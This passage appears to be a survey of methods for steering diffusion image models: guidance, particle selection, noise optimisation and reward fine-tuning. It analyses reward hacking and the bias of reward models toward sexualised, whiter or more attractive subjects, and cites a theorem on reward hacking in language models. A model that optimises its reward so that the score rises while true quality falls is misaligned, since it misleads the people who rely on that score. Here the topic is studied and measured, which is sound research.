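1. It sets the control to zero and runs the denoiser on $x_t$ to record the unguided noise prediction.
2. It adds $\gamma u_t$ to the noisy image, runs the denoiser again and computes the denoised estimate.
3. It adds up the three terms, differentiates the total with respect to $u_t$ and updates $u_t$.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has made $N$ updates.
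5. It applies an ordinary DDIM step to $x_t+\gamma u_t$ and moves on to the next noise level.

When plotted, the early controls showed the overall layout of the picture, and the later ones showed its edges and other fine details. Running time grows linearly with $N$. On a deblurring task with 50 sampling steps, two updates per step balanced time and quality well.

The main test was to undo a non-linear blur in 1,000 photographs of faces and 1,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. LPIPS uses a neural network to estimate how different two images look. Lower LPIPS distances are better, as with the Fréchet inception distance (FID).

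| Method | Faces, LPIPS | Faces, FID | ImageNet, LPIPS | ImageNet, FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPS | 0.752 | 249.0 | 0.888 | 346.8 |
| MPGD | 0.636 | 114.0 | 0.832 | 149.0 |
| RED-diff | 0.362 | 64.6 | 0.416 | 78.1 |
| RB-Modulation | 0.064 | 19.9 | 0.249 | 47.6 |
| NDTM | 0.046 | 14.2 | 0.163 | 34.3 |

RB-Modulation, as the researchers ran it, is NDTM with $\gamma=1$ and without the two penalties. Its scores are close to NDTM's, which suggests that most of the gain over DPS comes from the search at each step. The advantage nearly disappears on easier tasks. For filling in faces with 90% of their pixels missing, DPS reached an FID of 20.2 and NDTM 20.1. For enlarging small images of faces fourfold, RB-Modulation had the better FID, 18.2 against 19.0.

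NDTM can also handle photographs whose blur is unknown, by updating a model of the blur along with the control. On 100 faces with Gaussian blur, NDTM took about 7 minutes per image and reached an FID of 55.2. Another method, DMPlug, took 51 minutes and reached 69.4. With 18 minutes per image, NDTM's FID fell to 47.3.

To test style, the researchers paired 1,000 text prompts with paintings and steered Stable Diffusion 1.4 toward each painting's style. NDTM's distance from the reference style was 475.6, compared with 498.9 for MPGD and 508.3 for another method, FreeDoM. NDTM also matched the prompts slightly better, with a CLIP score of 31.3, compared with 30.2 for MPGD and 30.9 for FreeDoM. This is weaker evidence than the deblurring result because the style measure and the cost that NDTM minimises both compare CLIP features, so a method that exploited flaws in those features would also score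 well.

Raising the terminal weight at first made the deblurred images more accurate and more natural. But as the weight grew without limit and the penalties stopped mattering, the images looked worse. A large $\gamma$ could also make the sampler overshoot. A lower terminal cost therefore did not always mean a better picture, even though the cost compared each candidate with a real photograph.

### Style control without a penalty

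Rout, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *RB-Modulation*, took this limit deliberately. They wanted to copy the style of a single reference image without training, and their theory led them to let the terminal weight go to infinity. The penalty on the control then drops out, and the program minimises only

$$\lVert \Psi(x_{\text{ref}})-\Psi(\hat x_0)\rVert^2$$

where $\Psi$ is a network that extracts a description of an image's style. At each noise level, the control starts at zero and the program makes a fixed number of gradient updates. Stopping after a few updates also keeps the control small, which may be why the method does well without an explicit penalty.

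A style cost can copy unwanted subject matter from the reference image, such as an object in a painting, along with its style. To reduce this, Rout and colleagues combined the cost with a change to the model's attention layers, which relate regions of the picture to the prompt. The modified layers process the text and the reference image separately and then average the results.

For large models, differentiating through the whole denoiser takes a lot of memory, so the researchers propose a variant that avoids it. The program treats the clean image as a free variable and looks for the $x_0$ that minimises

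$$\lVert \Psi(x_{\text{ref}})-\Psi(x_0)\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert x_0-\hat x_0\rVert^2$$

The second term keeps $x_0$ near the denoised estimate. The gradient now passes only through the style network, and the sampler continues from the adjusted estimate. This saves computation, but the calculation no longer includes how the denoiser would respond to a change in the noisy image.

### Variational Optimal Guidance

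That response is central to Variational Optimal Guidance (VOG), which Wang and colleagues introduced in *Variational Optimal Control for Diffusion Guidance* in October 2026. They multiply the gradient of the reward by the transpose of the denoiser's Jacobian, a table of how strongly each number in the denoised estimate depends on each number in the noisy image. If $f$ is the reward and $J_t$ the Jacobian, the correction is proportional to

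$$J_t^\top\,\nabla f(\hat x_0)$$

The researchers analyze this product in a simplified model, in which all clean images lie in a flat subspace and the denoiser is exact and linear. They prove that the correction never points out of this subspace, so it cannot push a sample away from it. They do not claim the same for real denoisers.

For a reward from outside the model, the VOG formula is essentially the DPS gradient, since differentiating $\Phi(\hat x_0(x_t))$ with respect to $x_t$ gives the same Jacobian. It therefore has the same error when many different images are still possible. Wang and colleagues tested VOG only on the difference between the model's own predictions with and without a class label, which is the quantity that classifier-free guidance amplifies, and not on an outside reward. Their experiments show that VOG can improve classifier-free guidance, but not that it can follow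 an arbitrary cost.

On ImageNet, adding VOG to classifier-free guidance improved the FID, where lower is better, in all twelve combinations of three guidance versions with four pairings of model and image size. For DiT-XL/2, the FID fell from 2.27 to 2.04 with 250 sampling steps and from 7.58 to 4.44 with 25. In the 250-step test, precision, which measures how realistic individual images are, fell from 0.829 to 0.756, while recall, which measures variety, rose from 0.584 to 0.607. To save time, the program approximates the full Jacobian product and recomputes the approximation only every few steps, so the theorem does not cover this version.

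### Revising the whole trajectory

A program can score the finished image and then revise every step that led to it, which avoids both the denoised estimate and the greedy choice. Chang, Kim and Ye (2025), in *Training-Free Reward-Guided Image Editing via Trajectory Optimal Control*, use this approach to edit existing pictures. They note that following a reward's gradient in the pixels tends to produce unrealistic, adversarial images. Scoring the denoised estimate can damage the picture's structure when the reward is complex.

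The program first finds a trajectory that ends at the source image. It computes the gradient of the reward at that endpoint and carries the gradient backward through the steps to find how a change at each step would affect the final reward. It then adjusts all the controls together, reruns the sampler and repeats. A penalty on the size of the controls discourages large departures from the original trajectory. Each round requires a full run of the sampler and a full backward pass, which is a lot of computation for one image.

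### Selecting instead of differentiating

Steering can also work without gradients. In best-of-N sampling, a program generates $N$ images and keeps the one with the highest score. The score can come from a human judge or any program that returns a number. Rare goals require many images. If a model produces the wanted kind of image once in 1,000 tries, a user needs 693 images to have an even chance of getting one.

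Particle methods select images earlier, while they are still being generated. The program runs several noisy images, called particles, side by side and scores their denoised estimates at intervals. It then resamples them, copying the promising particles and deleting the weak ones. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment*, describe the main danger, particle collapse, in which most or all of the surviving images descend from a single particle. With a 50-step DDIM sampler and four particles, resampling gave a best ImageReward score of 0.636, worse than the 0.682 from best-of-four. DDIM usually adds no fresh noise, so the copies may have had little chance to diverge. With a noisier 100-step sampler, resampling scored 0.826 and best-of-four scored 0.742.

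A formula that Kim and colleagues derive explains how samples can replace gradients. If the noisy image is the clean image plus noise of size $\sigma_t$, then

$$\nabla\log h_t(x_t)=\frac{1}{\sigma_t^2}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[x_0\mid x_t]-\mathbb{E}_p[x_0\mid x_t]\Big)$$

The first average gives more weight to finished images with high rewards, and the second is the ordinary denoised estimate. The exact correction therefore points from the ordinary estimate toward the reward-weighted average. The formula doesn't use the reward's derivative, so a program can estimate the correction from a set of scored samples. In the example with outcomes of +1 and −1 and a cost of $2x^2$, the two averages are equal, so the formula correctly gives zero.

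Kim and colleagues propose Best-of-N Guidance, which replaces the first average with the best denoised estimate among the current particles. It leaves the best particle alone and pulls the others toward it, without deleting any. In the test with the 100-step sampler, its best-of-four score was 0.894. They also measured the average quality of four images per prompt from Stable Diffusion 1.5, on one A100 graphics processor. They steered with ImageReward and tested separately with GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether a picture contains what the prompt specifies.

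| Method | Source of the correction | ImageReward | GenEval | Time for four images | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | none | −0.001 | 0.426 | 7.1 s | 8.9 GB |
| Universal Guidance | gradients | 0.326 | 0.355 | 58.4 s | 28.2 GB |
| DATE | gradients | 0.364 | 0.438 | 32.9 s | 24.7 GB |
| LiDAR | samples generated in advance | 0.384 | 0.478 | 13.4 s | 8.9 GB |
| Best-of-N Guidance | current particles | 0.506 | 0.511 | 8.1 s | 8.9 GB |

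Universal Guidance raised the score it was optimising but satisfied fewer prompts than the unsteered model, and it took eight times as long. Errors in the denoised estimate also affect selection. Kim and colleagues warn that early estimates are too noisy to guide the particles, while late guidance comes after the main features of the picture have settled, so the user has to find a suitable range of steps for each model. The gains were also smaller on SDXL, a larger model, where Best-of-N Guidance with four particles and 50 steps scored 0.606 on GenEval, slightly below the 0.613 of plain best-of-four.

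A program can also compute the steering directions before sampling begins. In *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models*, Wang, Belkin and Wang (2026) do this using example images of the wanted category. While the image is still very noisy, their program nudges the pixels using the difference between the statistics of the examples and those of the full dataset. Later, it adds a fixed vector to the activations, the intermediate numbers inside the network. The researchers find this vector by adding a little noise to labelled images and learning which pattern of activations separates the target from everything else. On CIFAR-10, 96.6% of the resulting images belonged to the requested class, compared with 77.1% for a leading gradient-based method, and sampling was 16 times faster. The method needs examples and separate preparation for each new goal, but it can then generate any number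 of images with little extra computation.

### Optimising the starting noise

A program can also steer the image by adjusting all of the starting noise. It generates an image, computes the gradient of the image's reward with respect to the noise, adjusts the noise and repeats. It scores the finished image rather than a denoised estimate, so it avoids the estimate's error. However, the gradient must be computed back through every sampling step, and over many steps it can explode or vanish. Earlier methods of this kind took between 10 and 40 minutes per image.

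*ReNO* (Eyring, Karthik and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by using models that generate an image in a single step. Developers make such models by training a new network to reproduce in one step what a slower diffusion model does in many. ReNO updates the noise up to 50 times and takes 20 to 50 seconds per image.

Ordinary noise is what the model learned to turn into pictures, so the program tries to keep the optimised noise ordinary. If the noise $\varepsilon$ consists of $d$ numbers, the program adds to the reward the term

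$$K(\varepsilon)=(d-1)\log\lVert\varepsilon\rVert-\tfrac12\lVert\varepsilon\rVert^2$$

This is largest when the length of the noise vector is $\sqrt{d-1}$, about the length of random Gaussian noise. It controls only the length, so a vector can have the right length and still contain a pattern that random noise would almost never produce.

Eyring and colleagues therefore also combine four scores, from CLIP and three models of human preference, hoping that a flaw in one will not appear in the others. They limit the number of updates too, because the highest-scoring image might be an adversarial one that exploits the scores. In a simple demonstration that rewarded the amount of a single colour in the picture, the car changed colour first and then the background, but the picture did not turn into a solid block of colour. In user studies, people preferred ReNO's images nearly twice as often as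 those from SDXL and about as often as those from Stable Diffusion 3, a much newer model.

### Changing the model itself

The methods described so far have to be applied again for every image. Reward fine-tuning instead changes the network's weights so that its ordinary output scores higher. *Reward Score Matching* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) shows that many fine-tuning methods train the network toward the same kind of target, which is the pretrained score plus an estimate of the optimal steering correction. The methods differ mainly in how they estimate that correction.

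Policy-gradient methods, such as DDPO and DPOK, come from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. They treat each sampling step as an action. They generate images, score them and make the steps that led to high scores more probable. To estimate the correction at one step, they multiply the noise added at that step by the reward of the finished image and average over many images. If noise in some direction tends to precede better images, the average points in that direction. The reward does not have to be differentiable, and Lee and colleagues find the estimate unbiased. However, the estimate becomes increasingly unreliable near the end of sampling.

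Direct backpropagation uses the reward's gradient instead. ReFL scores a denoised estimate of the image partway through sampling and adjusts the model's weights to raise that score. DRaFT runs the sampler to the end and sends the gradient back through all the steps or only the last few. Lee and colleagues find that these gradient estimates vary less from sample to sample than policy-gradient estimates. But gradients computed from a denoised estimate are severely biased when the image is still mostly noise.

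Adjoint Matching, from Domingo-Enrich and colleagues, uses the reward's gradient but aims at the tilted distribution. The program generates complete trajectories with the memoryless noise schedule and computes the gradient of the reward on each finished image. It then carries the gradient backward through the pretrained model's steps, which gives a vector $\tilde a_s$ at each time $s$. The negative of this vector is an estimate of the direction in which the image should move. For flow matching, the training loss is

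$$\sum_s\left\lVert\frac{2}{\sigma(s)}\big(v_{\text{new}}-v_{\text{old}}\big)+\sigma(s)\,\tilde a_s\right\rVert^2$$

where $v_{\text{old}}$ and $v_{\text{new}}$ are the movements predicted by the original and fine-tuned networks. The loss is smallest when the difference between the networks matches the direction that the reward calls for. Training therefore becomes an ordinary regression problem, like the one that produced the original model. The full equation for carrying a gradient backward contains extra terms that average to zero at the optimum, and leaving them out reduces both computation and random error. The researchers prove that the only solution at which the expected loss stops changing is the optimal control.

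In their experiments, Adjoint Matching followed prompts best, with a CLIP-based score of 31.7, against 30.1 for the version of DRaFT that sends gradients through 40 steps and 28.3 for the original model. Adjoint Matching and this version of DRaFT were much closer on human preference (24.5 and 24.1) and diversity (37.2 and 36.5). The gap in diversity is smaller than the standard error of either score. Adjoint Matching's advantage over the best direct methods is therefore clearer for following prompts than for preserving diversity.

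Wang and colleagues pair VOG with a fine-tuning method, Distilled Variational Optimal Control (DVOC). DVOC generates an image, then takes two gradient steps to increase its reward, changing the image's latent by at most 10% of its length. It then trains the model to produce the adjusted image, rather than to copy a model running VOG, as the name might suggest. To save computation, it sends gradients through only three of the nine sampling steps. The training changes a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the original network.

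The training method DVOC updated the image model Z-Image-Turbo using two rewards. After 20 updates, the average score on one reward, the preference model HPSv3++, had risen from 6.7 to 13.8, while the score on the other, based on CLIP, had barely changed. Four of the five scores not used in training also rose, but the fifth, an image-quality rating from the model DeQA, fell from 4.44 to 4.24. It also fell with all four rival training methods. The experiment used a single random seed and no human judges, so it doesn't show whether people would prefer the new images.

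Training is also starting to take less compute. Lee and colleagues used their analysis to decide which sampling steps should get the most computation. Their redesigned method scored 0.97 on GenEval with an estimated one-fifth of the training compute of an earlier policy-gradient method.

### What each family needs

| Family | Gradients | Access to the model | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
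| Scoring the denoised estimate (DPS) | Of the cost and usually the denoiser | Weights and intermediate steps | A backward pass at each guided step |
| Search at each step (NDTM, RB-Modulation) | Of the cost and usually the denoiser | Weights and intermediate steps | Several forward and backward passes per step |
| Revising the whole trajectory | Of the reward and all the sampling steps | Weights and intermediate steps | Repeated full runs, forward and backward |
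| Best-of-N | None | Finished images only | $N$ full runs |
| Particle methods | None | Intermediate steps | Several runs side by side, plus scoring |
| Directions computed in advance | None during sampling | Weights and activations | Preparation for each goal, then little |
| Optimising the starting noise (ReNO) | Of the reward and the generator | Weights and starting noise | Up to 50 forward and backward passes with a one-step model |
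| Policy-gradient fine-tuning | Of the model, but not the reward | Permission to change the weights | Many scored images during training, then none |
| Fine-tuning with reward gradients (ReFL, DRaFT, Adjoint Matching, DVOC) | Of the reward and the model | Permission to change the weights | Training, then none |

Someone with an open-weight model can use every method here, but a customer of a hosted model can normally use only best-of-N unless the provider offers more control.

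Guidance doesn't change the model's weights, so anyone who wants the same effect needs the cost function and the modified sampler, and usually has to run extra computation for every picture. Fine-tuning stores the effect in the weights, which people can copy. DVOC's 20 updates took about two and a half hours on eight graphics processors, and the resulting adapter works with the ordinary nine-step sampler and no reward model. Once its creator publishes the adapter, other people can generate the changed images at normal speed without knowing what the reward was or how the training worked.

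## What happens when a well-meant objective is badly specified?

Most people who steer an image model want better pictures, and they often use a reward model to rate them. Steering makes high-scoring images more common, including those the reward model overrates. Researchers call the result reward hacking, where the score rises while the quality it is meant to measure gets worse. Steering can also change who appears in a picture, because some reward models give higher scores to certain kinds of people.

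### What the common reward models measure

Four reward models appear throughout this research. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers collected the training data, and *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) compares the instructions raters received.

| Reward model | Prompts and images | What the raters did | Built on |
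|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | Prompts that anonymous users typed into a web app, and the images it generated | Clicked the image they personally preferred | CLIP |
| HPS (version 2) | User prompts from a public collection, edited with a language model; images from ten generators | Ranked groups of images by aesthetic appeal, match to the prompt and image quality | CLIP |
| ImageReward | User prompts from the same collection, with several images for each | Rated match to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, then ranked the images | BLIP, another image–text model |
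| LAION Aesthetics | Single images, without prompts | Rated how good each image looked | A linear formula on CLIP features |

A common way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. It sets the probability that people choose image $A$ over image $B$ to

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

where $r$ is the score. Training adjusts the network until its scores predict the recorded choices. On this scale, people choose an image with a lead of 1 point about 73% of the time, and one with a lead of 2 points about 88% of the time. The choices only constrain the scores of images like those that people compared. For an image that a steering program has altered over many steps, the score may be a guess.

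*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four scores with human choices between images. CLIP similarity matched the human choice 60.3% of the time and HPS 72.9%, where guessing would give 50%. Two newer models, ICT and HP, reached 87.6% and 88.5%, although one of the two test datasets came from the same research group as ICT.

Even if a score matches quality on ordinary images, the highest-scoring images could be either excellent or overrated. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this problem to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. The more candidates a program compares, the more likely it is to select an overrated one.

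### Higher scores, worse pictures

Hong, Kao and colleagues trained the image model Janus-Pro with several rewards and tracked eight scores during training (*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, January 2026). One reward was HPS. Another came from Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present. A third came from ORM, a fine-tuned language model that judges whether an image matches its prompt. The researchers also combined HPS with the detector.

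Each reward mostly improved the scores that resembled it. Training on HPS raised HPS and the aesthetic score, but lowered the scores for composition and for matching the prompt. Training on the detector or ORM raised that reward but lowered HPS, the aesthetic score and an image-quality rating. PickScore and two other general measures showed no consistent improvement under any reward. The HPS run began to collapse soon after step 1,200 of about 3,000 planned.

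The images had flaws that the scores did not reflect. Training with HPS produced oversaturated colours, while training with the detector and ORM rewards produced simple scenes centred on an object. Under every reward, the model produced physically impossible shapes, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

To find out why no reward prevented this, the researchers collected 202 pairs of images, each with one image that had visible artifacts and one that did not. In the accuracy below, a tie counts as half right.

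| Score | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

With 202 pairs, random guessing would usually score between 43% and 57%. HPS is within that range, and the aesthetic score is slightly below it, which suggests it may favour flawed images. The detector and ORM instead gave both images the same score in more than 70% of pairs, so the model usually gets no penalty for an artifact. The researchers built ArtifactReward themselves as a remedy.

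Whether a flawed reward does more harm than good depends partly on how good the model already is. On WISE, a benchmark in which GPT-4o rates the images, training with HPS as the reward improved the 1-billion-parameter Janus-Pro on every measure. Its realism rose from 0.355 to 0.452 and its consistency with the prompt from 0.242 to 0.296. The 7-billion-parameter version scored much higher before training. The same reward raised its aesthetic rating from 0.553 to 0.653 but lowered its realism from 0.547 to 0.475 and its consistency from 0.434 to 0.416.

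Janus-Pro generates an image as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model generates text, so it is not a diffusion model. The results for the 202 pairs still apply to diffusion because they concern scores of finished images, but a diffusion model might behave differently during training.

Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025) report examples from image diffusion in *MIRA*. They studied Direct Noise Optimization (DNO), which adjusts the sampler's random noise and leaves the model unchanged. When they asked Stable Diffusion 1.5 for a picture of a fly and optimised the image's aesthetic score, DNO produced a high-scoring image with no fly in it. When they rewarded darkness, the picture became almost completely black, and the white cat that the prompt asked for was missing. When they rewarded small file size, the picture became nearly blank.

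The darkness and file-size scores measured exactly what their formulas described, but the user also wanted the picture to show its subject, and the formulas left that out. Zhai and colleagues used such simple rewards as stress tests because the failure is easy to see. They also measured the distance between DNO's images and a set of 900 ordinary ones from the same model. It was 0.281, compared with 0.063 for their own method, MIRA.

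Diffusion models also show the trade-offs between scores that Hong and colleagues found. When Ba and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5-Turbo to raise only CLIP similarity, that score rose 7.3% after 400 steps, while HPS fell 2.8% and HP fell 4.4%.

A much larger set of human votes did not remove the problem. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on about 5 million votes from Arena, a site where users choose between images from two unnamed models. They used it to train FLUX.2-dev, an image model with 32 billion parameters. At its best checkpoint, a Gemini model acting as judge chose the new images over the original model's only 50.7% of the time. With PickScore as the reward, the figure was 46.1%. The figures were lower for Ideogram 4, which began as the highest-ranked open-weight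 model on Arena, at 26.6% with the Arena reward and 33.4% with PickScore.

In the FLUX.2 runs, the images increasingly left out things described in the prompt. Ban and colleagues attribute this to using a single overall score. A vote does not record why somebody preferred an image, so a gain in beauty can make up for a missing object. Beauty is also easier to improve, so training keeps making the images more beautiful while more objects go missing.

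### Changing the people in the picture

A user who asks for a fly can see that it is missing, but other effects are harder to notice in a single image. In April 2026, Abdel Magid and colleagues published tests of whether reward models change the appearance of people in generated images when the prompt gives no reason for it.

The experiments used ReNO, which optimises the starting noise, with three one-step image models. The first test used prompts for full-body photos of people in everyday situations, such as eating a pizza, riding a bike or holding a book. Each prompt specified a man or a woman, and most also named one of six racial or ethnic groups. For each prompt, the program generated an image, optimised the noise for 100 steps and compared the results.

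An automated classifier sorted the images into four levels, from neutral to high, and the researchers counted anything above neutral as "not safe for work". Optimising for PickScore raised the share of such images by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The paper reports these figures as percentages, but its formula calculates the difference between the rates before and after optimisation. The largest average increase, about 25 points, came from using PickScore with the model PixArt-α. As the score rose, people in some images lost their clothes or took on sexualised poses.

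The count includes images that the classifier rated only "low", so it does not measure explicit content alone. The researchers also warn that such classifiers may flag some kinds of bodies more readily than others. If this one is more sensitive to images of women, part of the gap could come from the measurement. However, the researchers also found a gap when they used a separate program to estimate how much of each visible person was bare skin, excluding the face. PickScore increased this proportion 2.3 times as much for women as for men.

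As a control, the researchers optimised a score based only on fine detail in the image. This score involves no training data, so it helps separate the effects of learned preferences from the effects of optimising the noise at all. The control is described in the main text as rewarding fine detail, but the formula in the supplement rewards its absence. The researchers caution that even this score may have social biases. PickScore increased both measures of sexualisation more than any other reward in the study.

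PickScore's training data may be part of the reason. Its raters were anonymous users who chose the images they preferred for their own prompts. Abdel Magid and colleagues note that an earlier audit found child sexual abuse material in the dataset. They did not test whether particular training images caused the effect.

The second test concerned race and gender. Each prompt named one of 15 occupations but no demographic group, as in "photo of a doctor working in a hospital". Image models rarely produce varied people for such prompts, so the researchers first searched for starting noise that produced, for example, a Black female doctor. Then they optimised that noise for each reward and classified the person again.

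| Reward | Images of non-White people that became White |
|---|---|
| HPS | 89.2% |
| ImageReward | 76.1% |
| CLIP | 36.2% |

HPS and ImageReward each turned more than 80% of the images of Black subjects into ones that the classifier labelled White. The great majority of images that began as White stayed White. ImageReward also changed more than 39% of images of women into images of men, and CLIP changed more than 26%.

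One possible flaw in the design is that the search had pushed the starting noise toward people whom the model seldom draws for these prompts, so almost any further change might move the picture back toward the model's default. That alone would not explain the results, because the share of subjects who became White varied so much between rewards. Non-White subjects were also more likely to keep their original classification when the researchers minimised a reward instead of maximising it.

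The racial classifier compares each generated image with portraits of real people who had reported their own race and gender. The researchers averaged the CLIP features of the portraits in each of eight groups, then assigned each generated image to the group with the most similar features. This may not match what a human viewer would see. HPS is itself a fine-tuned version of CLIP, so the reward and the classifier could share errors. However, ImageReward is built on a different model and had nearly as strong an effect.

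The researchers also scored sets of existing images that differed mainly in the race or gender of the person shown. HPS and ImageReward generally ranked White people highest and Asian people lowest, even when the prompt contained a negative word such as "dishonest". VQAScore, which uses a model to estimate whether an image matches the prompt, tended to rank White people highest for positive prompts and much lower for negative ones. For occupations, the gap between women's and men's scores followed US employment figures. The images also differed in details such as earrings or background, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled. But the pattern suggests these scores partly measure how typical a person looks for a role.

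### When the raters share the bias

The reward model may also predict people's choices correctly, while those choices reflect something other than image quality. Mannering and colleagues tested this in an October 2026 study. They showed 47 participants 20 sets of four faces and told them that every face was AI-generated, although half were real photographs. Some participants ranked the faces by image fidelity or quality, and others by aesthetic preference.

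The main analysis compared only the two real photographs in each set, so generator flaws could not affect the result. Participants tended to give the higher rank to the face they later rated more attractive, whether ranking by quality (p = 0.0018) or by preference (p = 0.0006). The effect was stronger for preference (p = 0.028). Because participants rated attractiveness after ranking, some may have adjusted their ratings to fit their choices.

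Reward models showed the same tendency. The researchers edited 100 faces, changing one of 40 attributes at a time, to produce 16,000 images. Attractiveness correlated more strongly than any other attribute with the scores from PickScore (0.64), HPS version 2.1 (0.68) and two other preference models. For ImageReward the correlation was 0.30, and three other attributes had stronger correlations. This may be because the instructions for ImageReward's raters covered fidelity and harmlessness and put the least emphasis on personal taste. Neither CLIP nor LAION Aesthetics showed this pattern. The edits could have changed other features by accident, but HPS version 3 also gave higher scores to attractive faces in unedited photographs, with a correlation of 0.35.

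Mannering and colleagues then steered image models with HPS version 2.1 and the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". They measured attractiveness with a separate network on a scale from 0 to 1. After 20 steps of ReNO, average attractiveness had risen from 0.15 to 0.87 for PixArt-α and from 0.49 to 0.69 for SDXL-Turbo, contrary to the prompt. PixArt-α's HPS score also rose, from 0.284 to 0.348, even though HPS is supposed to reward a match with the prompt.

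In a further test with 300 faces, 61 changed from male to female and only 3 from female to male. Nearly all the faces whose apparent age changed became younger. ImageReward had shifted women in occupational pictures toward looking male, so the direction of the gender change depends on the reward and the subject.

This bias could affect model rankings too. The researchers used their participants' choices to simulate a leaderboard, matching attractive generated faces against less attractive real ones. The generated faces finished about 124 points ahead on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess. Because the contest was constructed, it shows that the bias can distort a ranking but not that it has distorted any existing one. The result also means that a developer could move up a leaderboard by making generated faces more attractive.

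Collecting more votes of the same kind would only make the reward model better at predicting a preference that has little to do with image quality.

### Why a penalty does not correct the score

The usual defence against reward hacking is a KL penalty. A stronger penalty reduces the guidance weight $w$ in the tilting factor $e^{wr}$, but it does not correct errors in the reward $r$.

Suppose that for some prompt, 80% of a model's images are ordinary, 19% are good and 1% are garishly oversaturated. The reward model gives them scores of 0, 1 and 2, but people would rate their true quality as 0, 1 and −1. Tilting then has these effects:

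| Weight $w$ | Ordinary | Good | Oversaturated | Average score | Average true quality | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 19% | 1% | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 1 | 58% | 37% | 5% | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| 1.5 | 43% | 46% | 11% | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 9% | 44% | 47% | 1.37 | −0.03 | 1.96 |
| 5 | 0.3% | 11% | 88% | 1.88 | −0.77 | 3.88 |

At first, steering helps because it turns ordinary images into good ones faster than it produces oversaturated ones. Past a weight of about 1.5, true quality falls while the score keeps rising. A strong penalty keeps the model in the early rows of the table. But at every positive weight, the share of oversaturated images grows by a larger factor than the share of good ones, so even the best setting makes oversaturated images 11 times as common as they were without steering.

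Khalaf and colleagues prove a general version of this pattern. Under certain conditions, average true quality either keeps moving in one direction as optimisation gets stronger or changes direction exactly once. Reward hacking is the case where quality rises and then falls, and they call the peak the hacking threshold. Their paper concerns language models and methods that select from several finished samples, but the theorem also covers exponential tilting, which has the same form for images. Finding the peak requires some measure of true quality, because you can't tell from the reward alone that the model has passed it.

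The same happens with biased scores. Suppose a model draws White and non-White doctors equally often, and the weighted reward is 2 points higher for the White doctors. Tilting makes 88% of the doctors White. A penalty twice as strong halves the gap to 1 point, but 73% of the doctors are still White. Only removing the difference in scores or abandoning the reward would restore the original balance.

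What the penalty measures matters as well. DNO already included a penalty on unusual noise, but Zhai and colleagues show that a tiny change in the noise can produce a very different image. MIRA penalises a change in the images instead. It adds to the negative reward a multiple, $\beta$, of the KL divergence between images from the optimised noise $z$ and those from the original noise $z_0$. This divergence is too hard to compute, so the program replaces it with

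$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\sigma_t^2\Big(\lVert s(x_t\mid z_0)\rVert^2-\lVert s(x_t\mid z)\rVert^2\Big)\right]$$

where $s$ is the diffusion model's score, the direction toward more probable images. The formula compares only how large the scores are along the two trajectories. Two very different images could therefore receive no penalty, and the result can be negative, which a true KL divergence cannot.

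MIRA nevertheless worked well. In a study with 100 participants, people preferred its images to DNO's in 80.3% of comparisons on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but in only 55.8% on the larger SDXL. They preferred its images to ReNO's in 63.4% of comparisons on SDXL-Turbo. Reward hacking returned when $\beta$ was small, and the reward hardly improved when $\beta$ was large. Zhai and colleagues also compared MIRA with methods that generate several samples and select among them, giving each method the same running time. One of these, DAS, won most of the comparisons on aesthetic quality.

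### Combining rewards and stopping early

Combining several rewards might cancel out their flaws if those flaws differ. In the Janus-Pro experiments, HPS and the object detector together gave steadier, more moderate gains than either alone, but the pictures were still oversaturated and contained artifacts. Neither reward reliably penalised warped shapes, so the combination could not do so either.

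Ba and colleagues tested four weighted combinations of the CLIP, HPS, ICT and HP rewards on Stable Diffusion 3.5-Turbo. All four scores improved over the original model's for between 12.4% and 13.4% of images, depending on the weights, compared with 13.7% when they trained on HP alone, the best single reward. Combining rewards did reduce the share of images that got worse on all four scores, from 4.1% to between 2.6% and 3.7%.

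Their alternative sets a separate target for each prompt. Before training, the program generates 50 images per prompt and picks out those for which no other image is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. Training then moves the other images toward the scores of this group. Ba and colleagues argue that ordinary training causes reward hacking because it uses one upper limit for all prompts, although some prompts allow higher scores than others. In the loss they describe, that limit is a constant, so it doesn't affect the direction of training. A more likely benefit is that the new targets are scores the model's own images have already reached, whereas the ordinary loss always pushes scores higher.

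With this method, 17.1% of images improved on all four scores. Ten annotators preferred its images to those from a weighted combination in 79.6% of comparisons, and to those from HP alone in 61.3%. The full system also uses a vision-language model to check for early signs of reward hacking at intervals during training. If the check finds any, the system removes the reward responsible and returns to an earlier checkpoint. On 200 test images, GPT-4o's judgments of whether hacking had occurred matched those of human experts 90.5% of the time.

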